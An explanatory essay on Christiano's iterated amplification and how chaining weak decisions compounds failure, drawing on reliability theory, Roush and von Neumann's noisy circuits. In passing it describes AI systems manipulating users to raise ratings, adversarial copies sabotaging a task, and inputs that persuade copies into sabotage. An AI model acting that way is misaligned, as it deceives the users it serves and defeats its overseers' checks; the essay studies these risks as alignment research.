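# How Combining Weak Decisions into a Stronger Policy Compounds the Chance of Failure

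## What amplifying a policy means, and what counts as failure

In AI research, a policy is a rule or trained system that maps what an agent observes to what the agent does. Amplification means building a stronger policy by calling a weaker one many times and combining the results. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this in 2016, first calling it "policy amplification" and later "capability amplification". He wanted a way to build AI systems that outperform people and still do what people want.

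Later that month he described a problem with the idea. Each call to the weak policy has some chance of going badly. If one bad call is enough to spoil the result, the stronger policy fails more often than the weak one. Amplifying the stronger policy raises the chance of failure again, and after enough rounds failure is close to certain.

### Why build a strong policy from weak decisions

Training an AI system requires a signal that separates good behaviour from bad. In Go, a program can check who won, and a person can judge driving by watching it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks such as setting economic policy, advancing a science or guarding a large computer network as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough of what the system observes to judge it. Feedback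 does arrive eventually, such as economic growth over several years, but a system learns very slowly from it. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. A system that optimises the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

In 2016, Christiano considered the alternatives and found problems with all of them. A system that imitates people does not improve on them, and one that takes whatever actions look good to people is limited by their judgment. A simple goal, such as minimising the probability that a bridge falls down, leaves out nearly everything people care about, and writing out the complete goal would be a massive project. He therefore tried to define "better" without defining "good". He proposed starting with a policy that people already trust and repeatedly applying a procedure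 that improves it by spending more time and computation on each decision.

His example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The weak policy, asked directly, replies that it does not know. A person with twenty seconds and access to the weak policy can do better. They first ask how to quantify solubility, and learn that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. They then ask how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble. The amplified policy consists of the person, the three calls, and the way the person combines the answers.

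The example uses only three calls, but amplification can involve many more. Christiano's general statement of the problem allows the procedure a full day and assumes a weak policy that takes one second per run. In 2017 he described a person who consults an AI assistant thousands of times within an hour.

Some abilities are hard to split up this way. People who have learned to translate from many examples often cannot say how they do it, so there is no obvious way to divide a French sentence among helpers who each see a fragment without making the translation worse. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that loss. He hopes that the abilities that remain are still enough for general reasoning, but treats this as an open question.

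### The cycle, and the tree inside it

An amplified policy is slow because each answer takes many calls. Before the next round, it has to be made fast again through distillation, which means training a fast model to imitate it.

Christiano and his co-authors gave the cycle a concrete form in 2018. A human expert receives a question and puts a fixed number of sub-questions to copies of a model in training, seeing each answer before writing the next sub-question, and then answers the original question. The model trains to predict the answers that this team of expert and copies produces. At first the model answers at random, so the expert can only deal with questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those simple answers, the expert can split slightly harder questions into simple ones. The model then learns the harder answers too, and the team stays modestly ahead of it. To save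 the expert's time, a second model learns how the expert splits questions and recombines answers, and replaces the expert when the team generates training data.

The method learned five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-node graph, almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers did. But Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program in place of the human expert, and they acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

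Suppose each round combines n decisions. After one round, a decision rests on n calls to the original weak policy. After two rounds, it rests on n calls to a policy that itself makes n calls, for a total of n², and after t rounds the total is nᵗ. With ten calls per round, six rounds come to a million calls. The process can be drawn as a tree, with the original question at the root, sub-questions at the branches, and decisions small enough for the weak policy at the leaves.

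Nobody runs the whole tree. For example, the toy problems in OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* can be solved by joining small deductions, such as two short paths into a longer one, but joining all of them by hand would take exponential effort. The distilled model instead answers in one go. According to Christiano and colleagues, if all goes well, it approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert, though the method it learns internally will generally look nothing like the tree.

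The tree's failures can carry over to the next model, though. If an amplified policy gives a bad answer one time in ten, then a tenth of the answers that the next model trains on are bad, and a model that imitates them perfectly will give bad answers at the same rate. A model that imitates imperfectly might smooth over some rare errors, or it might add new ones. Christiano thought that with distillation by imitation, reliability falls with each round unless something restores it.

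### The argument of October 2016

Christiano's numerical illustration rests on three premises:

1. The weak policy makes a bad decision 1% of the time.
2. One round of amplification combines ten of its decisions.
3. One bad decision among the ten is enough to make the combined result bad.

The amplified policy is then bad about 10% of the time. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter in an online textbook on AI safety, has the same premises and gives 9.6%, the figure for ten decisions that fail independently. Christiano added that with repeated amplification the failure probability could quickly approach 1 even if it started exponentially small.

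The first two premises are only sample values, and the argument depends on the third. It makes each of the ten decisions a single point of failure, meaning that one bad decision is enough to spoil the whole result. In the solubility question, some bad answers would do this and others wouldn't. If the weak policy had answered that 3,600 grams of salt dissolve in a litre, the person would have concluded that salt is more soluble than sugar. If it had answered 400 grams, the ratio would have been five instead of about six, and the person would still have concluded that sugar is more soluble. A person who has salted a pan of water might also find 3,600 grams absurd and ask again.

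Christiano claimed a loss of reliability only for amplification done "in a naive way", without checks or redundancy, so that any one bad decision spoils the result. His proposed remedy, reliability amplification, uses several copies of a policy to build one of similar ability that fails less often.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) studies chains with this structure. A weak model works towards a solution one step at a time, and the run is certain to end validly if every selected step is sound and brings the end closer. A step can go wrong because the model proposed nothing usable or because the selection procedure missed a usable proposal. The chance of an error somewhere in the run is at most the number of steps times the chance of an error at each step, so ten steps with a 1% chance of error each have at most a 10% chance of error overall. The chance that the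 run fails may be lower, because a bad step voids the guarantee but does not necessarily ruin the run.

### Wrong decisions and harmful ones

So far "bad" has covered two different things. A decision can be wrong, like a mistaken figure for the solubility of salt, or harmful, as when a copy of the policy works against the people it is supposed to help. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is the same, but the third premise is plausible for different reasons for each, and the remedies differ.

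Christiano had made a similar distinction a few months earlier in *Learning with catastrophes*, which defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He describes a learning system by two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the system earns if none occurs, and no amount of that reward makes up for a catastrophe.

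Capability and reliability differ in much the same way. Capability is how well a policy performs, and how hard a task it can handle, when it does not fail. Reliability is how rarely it fails. The failure probability, ε, is the chance that a decision is bad in whichever of the two senses applies.

Christiano gave what he called a crude definition of failure in the harmful sense. A benign policy is, roughly, one with no preferences at odds with those of its users, though it may still be incompetent. Suppose each copy of the weak policy is a random draw from a distribution P over policies. P is ε-close to benign if there is a distribution Q over benign policies whose total variation distance from P is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With ε at 0.01, no event can be more than one percentage point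 likelier under P than under Q. The probability that a copy is out to sabotage the work is zero under Q, so it is at most 1% under P.

One can also read the definition as a mixture:

P = (1 − ε) · B + ε · M

Here B is a distribution over benign policies and M can be anything. This follows because the part that P and Q share has a total weight of at least 1 − ε and contains only policies that Q could have produced, which are benign. The rest of P has a weight of at most ε, and the definition doesn't restrict it. Christiano assumes the worst case, in which one gets an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε an adversarial one that tries to do damage.

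By this standard, a wrong answer from a well-meaning copy is not a failure. A benign policy must also be benign on every input, so the risk depends on which copy one happens to draw, not on the question one asks. Christiano imagines many copies of himself working on a problem. Perhaps on one day in a million, a copy happens to feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The other copies do not share the urge, so a group might reduce the rate to one day in a billion. A clever argument that persuades a copy to sabotage the project is a different danger, because it would persuade ten copies just as well. Christiano calls such an input an attack and treats protection against attacks as a separate problem, security amplification. CeSIA's chapter blurs this distinction when it attributes the 1% failure rate to "rare or unusual inputs", which describes attacks better than chance failures.

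Christiano seems to attribute failures that don't depend on the input to the human at the start and the training procedure. Neither is perfectly reliable, so together they would keep ε above some minimum even if the copies only ever saw small, safe questions. This is plausible, but he did not estimate that minimum.

The 10% figure also depends on how the copies are drawn. Ten calls to separately drawn copies give ten chances of meeting the adversary, while ten calls to a single copy give only one, in which case the combination fails with probability ε, the same as a single call. Christiano's setting has separate draws, because he averages the distribution into one policy that in effect draws again at each call. A real system that runs a single trained model ten times could fall anywhere between the two cases.

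One harmful decision may spoil the whole result, for a reason that doesn't apply to honest mistakes. An adversarial copy somewhere in the tree can choose its reply to mislead or corrupt the copy that reads it, and if it succeeds, the damage can spread up to the root. But a copy that only reports how much salt dissolves in a litre of water can do very little harm beyond giving a false number. Whether one harmful decision spoils the result probably depends on how much each message can contain and how closely the reader checks it.

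Harm could also arise without a bad copy. Christiano imagines a group that asks one member what the user wants and another which behaviour would be best by those values. Both questions are innocuous and both members answer honestly, but together they may start the single-minded pursuit of a goal that nobody wanted the system to pursue. Reducing ε would not make this kind of failure less likely, so the ten-decision sum may underestimate the chance of failure in the harmful sense.

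Harmful decisions at the rates Christiano has in mind are much harder to observe than wrong answers, which are easy to count when someone knows the right ones. Christiano estimates that ten people, each writing a test query every thirty seconds for forty hours a week, would produce about two million queries in a year. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query would turn up about twice.

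## The arithmetic of one round and of many

### One round

Suppose an amplified policy makes n calls to a weak policy. Each call fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and one failure is enough to spoil the result. The result is then good only if every call is good. One call is good with probability 1 − ε and all n are good with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the amplified policy fails with probability

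1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1% and n = 10, all ten calls are good 90.44% of the time, and the amplified policy fails the other 9.56% of the time. The formula applies to both wrong and harmful decisions, as long as ε measures the same kind of failure throughout.

Adding up the ten probabilities gives Christiano's rounder figure of 10%. The sum is slightly too high because a run in which two calls fail adds to it twice, although only one result is lost. It can never be too low. This is the union bound:

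P(at least one call fails) ≤ nε

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, and it is exact if no two calls ever fail in the same run. If failures tend to occur together, the true figure is lower, but it can't drop below ε, because the result fails at least as often as any one call does. Ten calls that each fail 1% of the time make the result fail between 1% and 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the figure is about 9.6%. A developer who wrongly assumes independence might underestimate the risk, but by less than half a percentage point, or overestimate it almost tenfold.

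If the calls differ in reliability, the bound is the sum of their separate failure probabilities, and one unreliable call can account for most of it. Nine calls at 0.1% and one at 9% give a bound of 9.9%, about the same as ten calls at 1%.

### Many rounds

The tree for t rounds contains nᵗ calls to the original weak policy. Under the same assumptions, one bad call anywhere in the tree spoils the answer at the root, so the failure probability after t rounds is

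1 − (1 − ε)^(nᵗ)

One can also calculate the chance of failure one round at a time. A round of n calls turns a policy that succeeds with probability s into one that succeeds with probability sⁿ, and another round raises that to the nth power again. If the initial chance of failure ε is 1% and each round makes ten calls, the chance of failure rises to 9.56% after one round, 63.4% after two and 99.996% after three.

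Christiano claimed that this happens quickly even if the failure probability starts out exponentially small. Here are three starting points, with ten calls per round:

| Rounds | Calls in the tree | ε = 1% | ε = one in a million | ε = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.56% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 2 | 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 100,000 | about 100% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
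| 6 | 1 million | about 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 10 million | about 100% | 99.995% | 1% |
| 8 | 100 million | about 100% | about 100% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 1 billion | about 100% | about 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 100% | about 100% | 99.995% |

In every column, the chance of failure rises from about one in ten to near certainty in two more rounds. A smaller ε only delays this, because the number of calls grows exponentially too.

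To find how long the delay is, set the probability of success to one half:

(1 − ε)^(nᵗ) = 1/2

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, gives nᵗ ≈ ln 2 / ε. The number of rounds until failure reaches 50% is therefore roughly

t ≈ log(ln 2 / ε) / log n

For n = 10, this comes to 1.8 rounds when ε is 1% and 8.8 rounds when ε is one in a billion. Making the weak policy ten times more reliable adds one round.

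Ten calls per round is a small number, and larger rounds can pass a billion calls in far fewer than nine rounds, though one might object that nobody needs more than a billion. Christiano allows a full day at one second per run, so a round can hold 86,400 calls. If ε is one in a billion, the failure probability is still below 0.01% after one such round but reaches 99.94% after two.

A developer who knew the number of rounds in advance could in principle start with a policy reliable enough to survive them. Keeping failure below 1% after six rounds of ten calls requires an ε of about one in a hundred million. It would be hard to confirm that a policy is that reliable, because Christiano's ten testers, making two million queries a year between them, would expect to see only one failure every fifty years.

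### Why failure ends near certainty

Let p be the failure probability before a round and f(p) the failure probability after it:

f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fixed point is a value of p that a round leaves unchanged. Both 0 and 1 are fixed points, since a policy that never fails or always fails produces another that does the same. If n is at least 2, there are no others, because for any p strictly between 0 and 1, (1 − p)ⁿ is smaller than 1 − p, so f(p) is larger than p. Repeated rounds therefore raise any such p toward 1, the only fixed point above it.

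The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether nearby values move toward it or away from it. The slope is n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals n at p = 0. A tiny failure probability therefore grows about n-fold per round, so 0 is an unstable fixed point, and only a policy that never fails stays there. At p = 1 the slope is 0, so 1 is stable and nearby values approach it very quickly. With ten calls per round, a policy that succeeds one time in a hundred succeeds only one time in 10²⁰ after a single round.

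Distillation raises the failure rate further if it adds errors of its own. Suppose that on each call the distilled model has a probability δ of making a new error, independently of the errors it has copied. One round then changes a policy's success probability from s to (1 − δ)sⁿ. Zero is no longer a fixed point of the failure rate, because a round that starts at 0 ends at δ, so even a perfect start helps little. With δ = 1% and n = 10, a policy that began with no failures fails 1% of the time after one round, 10.5% after two, 67.2% after three and 99.999% after four. This is almost the same sequence as before, delayed by one round.

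Errors in the earliest distillation contribute most to the chance of failure. After three rounds, there are 111 chances for a new error to appear in the tree, with 100 from the first distillation, ten from the second and one from the third. A developer with limited resources for careful distillation would do best to devote most of them to the first round.

If distillation smoothed errors away instead, it would have to remove about nine in ten to cancel the growth from ten calls per round.

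### When one draw serves every call

Independence is the easiest assumption to drop. When the calls are fully dependent, so that a single draw of the policy answers every call in the tree, the failure probability is still ε after a hundred rounds.

For the cases in between, suppose that each group of n calls goes to one shared draw with probability ρ, and otherwise to n separate draws. In this model, ρ is also the correlation between the failures of any two calls in the group. One round fails with probability

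ρε + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

With ε = 1% and ten calls, the combined policy's failure probability is 5.3% when ρ is 0.5 and 1.9% when ρ is 0.9. If every later round works the same way, the failure probability for ρ = 0.9 passes 50% in the eleventh round, compared with the second round for independent calls. Small failure probabilities still grow with each round because the slope at zero, ρ + (1 − ρ)n, is above 1 unless the calls are completely dependent.

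So positive correlation between errors helps a chain that nobody checks. If a thousand runs of ten calls each contain a hundred bad calls, those calls spoil a hundred runs when they fall one to a run, but only ten when they fall ten to a run. The same bunching defeats a vote, because the voters are then wrong together. The runs that fail may also be worse, since every part of the tree is bad at once.

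How far this applies to a real system depends on why its calls fail. If training has given a model a harmful disposition, every copy of that model has it, and ρ is close to 1. Language models also choose their words partly at random, and an error caused by an unlucky choice in one call probably won't recur in the next.

### Counting single points of failure

The slope at zero was n because each of the n calls could spoil the result alone. Other ways of combining calls have other slopes. The structure of a combination determines, for every possible set of bad calls, whether the result is bad. If an additional bad call never turns a bad result good, the slope at zero equals the number of single points of failure, which are the calls that can spoil the result alone, regardless of the total number of calls.

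This follows from Russo's formula, which Grimmett (2016) presents in *The work of Lucio Russo on percolation* as a basic tool for studying random networks. An element is pivotal if changing its state, with all the others held fixed, would change the outcome. By this formula, the slope of the failure curve at any p equals the sum of every element's probability of being pivotal. When p is 0, all the other calls are good, so a call is pivotal only if it can spoil the result by itself. Grimmett notes that Barlow and Proschan's book on reliability theory has essentially the same equation.

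If each call has a very small probability ε of failing, a structure with a hundred calls but only three single points of failure fails with probability of about 3ε, while one with ten calls and no checks fails with probability of about 10ε. A structure with no single points of failure can fail less often than its individual calls.

Here is an example of the last kind. Alves, Baldasso and colleagues (2026), in *Percolation on hierarchical lattices*, study networks that grow by repeated substitution, in which each link gives way to a copy of a small starting network. One of their starting networks is a diamond with two routes from one end to the other, each made of two links. A signal gets across if both links on either route work. If a link works with probability s, the diamond works with probability

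2s² − s⁴

No single broken link can block the diamond. If each link fails 1% of the time, the diamond fails about 0.04% of the time, and a diamond made of diamonds fails less than once in a million. But the diamond is more reliable than its links only if they fail less than about 38% of the time. If s is the probability that a link works, this threshold is the solution to s = 2s² − s⁴ at s ≈ 0.618. Above that failure rate, the diamond fails more often than a single link, and repeatedly replacing each link with a diamond drives the probability of failure towards 1.

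Success is easier to recognize in networks than in answers, because we can tell when a signal has arrived, but we can't tell from two conflicting answers alone which is right. Majority voting is one way around this problem, and it creates a threshold of the same general kind.

Alves and colleagues also prove when such a threshold exists. For any structure in which an extra failure never helps, apart from the trivial case where the result copies one call, there is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if the slope is zero at both ends. The slope at p = 1 counts the calls that could each save the result alone when all the others are bad. A threshold therefore exists exactly when no single call can ruin or rescue the result by itself. There is never more than one threshold. *The shape of node reliability* (2017) reports an earlier proof of this for the same class of structures,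 called coherent systems. It also observes that putting a network inside itself amounts to applying its reliability formula to its own output, which is what each round of amplification does.

The theorem implies that a structure with exactly one single point of failure has no threshold, so repetition keeps raising the failure probability toward 1. Suppose that one call is indispensable and two others back each other up, so that the result fails if the first call fails or both of the others do. One round then turns a failure probability of p into p + p² − p³, which raises 1% to 1.01%. Reaching 50% from there takes about a hundred rounds. Nobody is likely to run that many, so in practice one single point of failure keeps reliability roughly where it was.

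A fixed structure has a whole number of single points of failure, but real problems vary in structure from question to question, so the average number matters. Suppose a quarter of questions have one single point of failure among their ten calls and the rest have none. With ε at 1%, a single failed call spoils the result in about 0.23% of runs. Two or more calls fail in 0.43% of runs. Even if all of those runs give bad results, the amplified policy fails at most about 0.66% of the time, compared with 1% for the weak policy. In general, when ε is small enough for double failures to be negligible, amplification improves reliability if the average number of single points of failure is below one and reduces it if the average is above one.

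### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong answers make no difference, like the 400 grams of salt. Suppose each bad call does damage with probability a, independently of the rest. The failure probability after one round is then

1 − (1 − aε)ⁿ

and the slope at zero is na. With ten calls, amplification starts to improve reliability once fewer than one bad call in ten does damage. If one in twenty does, the failure probability roughly halves every round.

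If one in five errors does damage, the failure probability doubles each round at first. It starts at 1% and passes 50% in the seventh round, five rounds later than in the unchecked case. It then levels off at about 84% instead of reaching 1, because even when all ten calls are bad, there is some chance that none of the errors matters. Harmless errors can therefore lower the final failure probability as well as slow its rise.

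Errors can also cancel. If the weak policy had overstated the solubility of both salt and sugar tenfold, the person would still have found that sugar is about six times more soluble. This breaks the assumption that an additional bad call never helps. In the extreme case, each bad call flips a yes-or-no answer, so any even number of bad calls cancels out. The failure probability is then (1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2. With ε = 1% and ten calls per round, it is 9.1% after one round, 43% after two and almost exactly 50% after three. It levels off there, which leaves the policy no better than a coin toss. Cancelling helps little in the early rounds because it takes two errors, and while errors are rare, most runs that contain any have only one.

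Neither effect is likely to help much against an adversarial copy, for which a is probably close to 1 wherever it has enough room in the message.

### Errors that later steps repair

Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, points out that the probability that every step of an argument is right shrinks as the argument gets longer. But we usually want to know whether the conclusion is right, and it can be right even if an earlier step was wrong.

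Her example is a mechanic who tells you that your car needs a new battery. You judge the mechanic to be 90% reliable, and there is an 80% chance that your judgment is correct. Multiplying gives 72%. But if you have misjudged the mechanic, the battery may need replacing anyway. Roush sets that chance at 50% for lack of further information, and the probability that you need a battery becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

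The same reasoning applies to a chain of steps. Let P be the probability that the current step is right, u the probability that the next step is right if this one is, and v the probability that the next is right if this one is wrong. The next step is then right with probability

uP + v(1 − P)

If v is zero, errors are permanent and the multiplication rule applies again. Roush gives the example of a painting that passes through fifteen hands on its way to an auction. If each transfer has a 99% chance of passing on the original, the buyer has only an 86% chance of getting it. Later handlers cannot correct an earlier error, because someone who has received a forgery cannot pass on the original.

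A modest chance of recovery greatly lowers the error rate of long chains. Suppose a correct position stays correct at each step with probability u = 99%, and a wrong one is corrected with probability v = 10%. Starting from a correct position, the chain is wrong 6.3% of the time after ten steps, 9.1% after a hundred and 9.1% after a thousand. Without recovery, the figures are 9.56%, 63.4% and 99.996%. With recovery, the error rate levels off at (1 − u)/(1 − u + v), where new errors appear as fast as old ones are corrected.

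How much recovery to expect depends on the question. Roush asks how plausible each line of an argument must be without the line before it for a longer argument not to make the conclusion less likely. She takes a premise that is 95% likely, links that are 95% reliable, and a middle line that is 50% likely to be true if its predecessor is false. An extra line then keeps the conclusion at 88% if that line would be 57% likely without its support (64% without her intermediate rounding). She concludes that each line needs to be roughly half plausible on its own. An answer to a yes-or-no question meets that standard almost automatically, but a specific figure, such as how many grams of salt dissolve in a litre of water, usually won't.

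Recovery helps less when rounds are nested. In a single long chain the error rate of each step stays fixed, but in repeated amplification the failure probability of one round becomes the error rate of every step in the next. What matters is then the slope at zero. Suppose each later step in a round of ten has a probability r of repairing an earlier error. The last step has nothing after it, so an error there always counts. An error in the step before it survives with probability 1 − r, an error one step earlier with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The slope is the sum

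1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)⁹

This comes to 6.5 if r is 10%, 2.0 if r is 50% and 1.1 if r is 90%, and it is always more than 1 unless repair is perfect. Repair within a round can greatly slow the growth of failure, but it can't reverse that growth while the last decision remains a single point of failure. To reverse it, either some errors in that decision have to be harmless, or something other than a single call has to determine the answer.

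Roush's art buyer can also hire an expert to examine the painting itself. If the buyer relies only on the expert, the fifteen transfers no longer matter and the only remaining risk is the expert's error. This works very well when someone can inspect the result directly, but Christiano proposed amplification largely for tasks where no person can.

### Whether smaller decisions fail less often

All of these calculations hold ε fixed while n varies, but splitting a task into more parts also makes each part easier. Roush discusses this for proofs, where filling in gaps adds steps but can make the proof more reliable, because several easy inferences replace a hard one. Splitting helps whenever n easy calls have a lower combined failure probability than the single hard call they replace. If a policy gets a hard question wrong 30% of the time, replacing it with ten sub-questions at 1% each lowers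 the failure rate to just under 10%, even though that is almost ten times the failure rate of each part.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) reports a small test of how splitting a task among AI workers affects accuracy. The task was to work out how value-added tax applies to a cross-border sale, which involves five decisions, such as which country's rules apply and whether the buyer or the seller must account for the tax. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers for 40 invented cases. The language model, tools and decisions stayed the same, and only the number of workers sharing the decisions changed. One worker handling all five decisions got 72% of cases right, five workers with one decision each got 77%, and two arrangements in between got 83%.

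If each of the five workers had failed as often as the single worker did, and any failure had spoiled the result, together they would have got only 19% right. Evidently the narrower jobs were easier, or some errors did no harm. The advantage of the middle arrangements is less certain, because their lead over the five workers was smaller than the margin Santos had set in advance. A single agent without the coordinating program, given a similar amount of text to work with, scored 6.5 points below one of the middle arrangements, but that difference could be due to chance.

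Santos then deliberately introduced faults. Every arrangement kept working when a worker timed out or a shared tool failed. A single false record in the correct format did much more damage. It lowered the accuracy of every arrangement, and the most finely divided ones lost the most, which reversed the earlier ranking. A timeout is easy to detect and can trigger a second attempt, but the next worker has no obvious reason to check a well-formed record. The pilot covered only one task and one family of models, so this finding is only suggestive, but it fits the arithmetic. Dividing the work made the individual decisions easier but left the final result more exposed to an unnoticed error.

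## What the theory of unreliable circuits proves

A computer combines a huge number of small operations, and each of its components sometimes gets one wrong. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) gave the first full analysis of how such errors affect the final result. He presented it in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published it in 1956. He was thinking of vacuum tubes and nerve cells, but his machines combine unreliable parts in much the same way as amplification combines unreliable decisions.

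The machines consist of gates. A gate reads signals from a few input wires and puts one signal, on or off, on an output wire. Each gate has a probability γ of putting out the opposite of the correct signal, independently of all the others. The probability that an input signal is wrong is ε. (Von Neumann's own notation is ε for the gate's noise and η for the error on its inputs.)

### Two bounds for one gate

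The main component in this part of the lectures is the majority gate, which takes three inputs and returns whichever value at least two of them share. It can compute as well as vote. For example, if one input is permanently off, the output is on only when both of the others are on.

When the three wires carry different signals, any one of them may be enough to make the output wrong. The output error is then at most

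γ + 3ε

This is the union bound again, with three calls instead of ten and with γ in place of the errors that distillation adds. The bound is always larger than ε. Von Neumann concluded that if each operation adds error in this way, a very deep machine can't achieve any kind of accuracy.

The same gate behaves very differently when its wires carry three independent copies of one signal. One wrong copy no longer matters, because the other two outvote it, so the output error is at most

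γ + 3ε²

If inputs are wrong 2% of the time and the gate fails 0.1% of the time, the first bound is 6.1% and the second is 0.22%. In the second case, error can shrink from one layer to the next, and von Neumann's method is to make that case occur as often as possible.

### The threshold at one sixth

The output of a voting gate is wrong if at least two inputs are wrong and the gate works, or if at least two are right and the gate fails. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. Adding up the two cases gives the exact output error:

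f(ε) = γ + (1 − 2γ)(3ε² − 2ε³)

Three independent outputs of this kind can go into another majority gate, and so on. If γ is 1% and the original signals are wrong 10% of the time, the error is 3.7% after one layer of voting, 1.4% after two and 1.03% after four. It then stays at 1.03%, because at that level each vote removes as much error as the gate adds.

That resting point is a fixed point of f. One fixed point is always at ε = ½, since voting on coin tosses produces another coin toss. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation whose smaller root is

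ε₀ = ½ (1 − √((1 − 6γ)/(1 − 2γ)))

For γ = 1% this gives 1.03%, and for γ = 8% it gives about 10.7%. At γ = 1/6 the square root is zero, so the lower fixed point merges with the one at ½. When γ is 1/6 or more, each vote makes signals that are better than a coin toss less reliable, and repeated voting drives the error to ½.

The figure of 1/6 comes from two opposing effects when the error is close to ½. A vote among three multiplies the error's distance from ½ by 1.5, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2γ. The two effects cancel when 1.5(1 − 2γ) = 1, which gives γ = 1/6.

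### Why his memory decays to one half

Without voting, a machine can't store even a single bit for long. Von Neumann's example is a component that feeds its output back into its own input, so that once switched on it should stay on. In every cycle it has a probability γ of flipping. Two flips cancel, so over many cycles the chance that the stored bit is wrong approaches 50%. He describes this end state as irrelevance, because the output no longer depends on the original input.

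Naive amplification approaches certain failure instead, because a spoiled decision stays spoiled. With γ at 1%, the memory has a 63% chance of flipping at least once in a hundred cycles, but in nearly a third of those cases it flips an even number of times and ends up right again. In naive amplification, all of those cases would be failures.

Which limit applies depends largely on how many different wrong answers are possible. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) studies wires that carry q different values. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong values, a signal that has lost all its information is wrong with probability (q − 1)/q, which is 50% for two values and 90% for ten. A written plan or a long calculation can go wrong in so many ways that a second error will almost never restore the right answer. Christiano's limit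 of 1 is therefore about right for such tasks, while a series of yes-or-no answers may behave more like von Neumann's memory.

### Voting after every decision

Von Neumann controlled errors by alternating layers that compute with layers that vote. Tan and colleagues call this interleaving the hallmark of his construction, and later proofs also use it.

Assuming for now that the voter never fails, interleaving can make the amplified policy more reliable than the weak policy it is built from. Three independent copies of the weak policy make each of the ten decisions, and the majority answer goes forward. If a single copy is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten decisions is wrong is then about 0.3%, compared with 9.56% without voting.

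Repeated rounds can go either way, depending on where they start:

| Starting error | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.03% | 0.0002% | about 0 |
| 3% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 23% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 13% | 39% | 98% |

The threshold is about 3.5%. Alves and colleagues proved that a threshold of this kind must exist when no single call can by itself make the result fail or succeed. Its value depends on how many decisions lie between votes. If each round has n decisions and each decision fails with probability ε, the failure probability after a round is roughly 3nε², so the threshold is near 1/(3n). For a hundred decisions per round, it is about a third of a percent.

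The error rate depends on when the votes happen as well as how many there are. Suppose three teams each make all ten decisions without checks and then vote once on the final result. This takes the same thirty calls as voting after each decision, but the result is wrong 2.6% of the time instead of 0.3%. A final vote helps only if each team is more likely to be right than wrong. After two unchecked rounds, each team is wrong 63.4% of the time, and if wrong answers agree with each other, the majority is wrong 69.6% of the time.

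In practice the voter can err too, and its errors enter at each of the ten decisions. No starting failure probability is safe if the voter errs more than about 0.09% of the time, though reliability can still decline slowly. If the voter errs once in a thousand votes, a failure probability that starts at 1% takes about six rounds to double and passes 50% in the fifteenth.

Von Neumann met the same difficulty, because his voters were ordinary gates with noise γ. In his design each computing gate reads three signals that have just been through a vote, so the error stays under control if

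γ + 3f(ε) ≤ ε

for some ε below ½. This is possible only if γ is below about 0.73%, far less than 1/6. To keep the final error at 2%, each gate may fail at most 0.41% of the time. He added that the figure of 0.73% had no absolute significance, since further votes at each step would raise it.

He also found that the method requires far too large a machine. Each additional layer triples its size, so a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which he reckoned was more than the number of electrons in the universe. Amplification would similarly take 30ᵗ calls instead of 10ᵗ, or 729 million instead of one million for six rounds. With distillation, each training example would take only 30 calls instead of 10, however many rounds came before it.

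### Getting past the last gate

Voting cannot reduce the chance of a wrong answer below γ, the chance that a single gate fails. One gate produces the final output, and if that gate fails, the answer is wrong even when all its inputs are correct.

Von Neumann removed this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same signal, and reading the answer from the share of wires that are on. In his worked case, a bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of its wires are on, no if at most 7% are, and a malfunction if the share is in between. No single gate can change the reading of a large bundle, and the chance that enough gates fail at once to change it approaches zero as N grows.

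Computing with bundles still lets errors build up, because an operation on two bundles can produce a bundle with about as many wrong wires as both of them together. Each computing stage therefore needs a restoring stage after it, which moves a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on, and a bundle that is mostly off closer to fully off. Von Neumann built one from two layers of NAND gates, whose output is off only if both inputs are on. If a fraction α of the incoming wires is on, the fraction of outgoing wires that are on is about

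2α² − α⁴

This is the formula for the diamond network, with the same dividing point at 0.618, because the output of the two layers of gates is on when both wires in at least one of two pairs are on.

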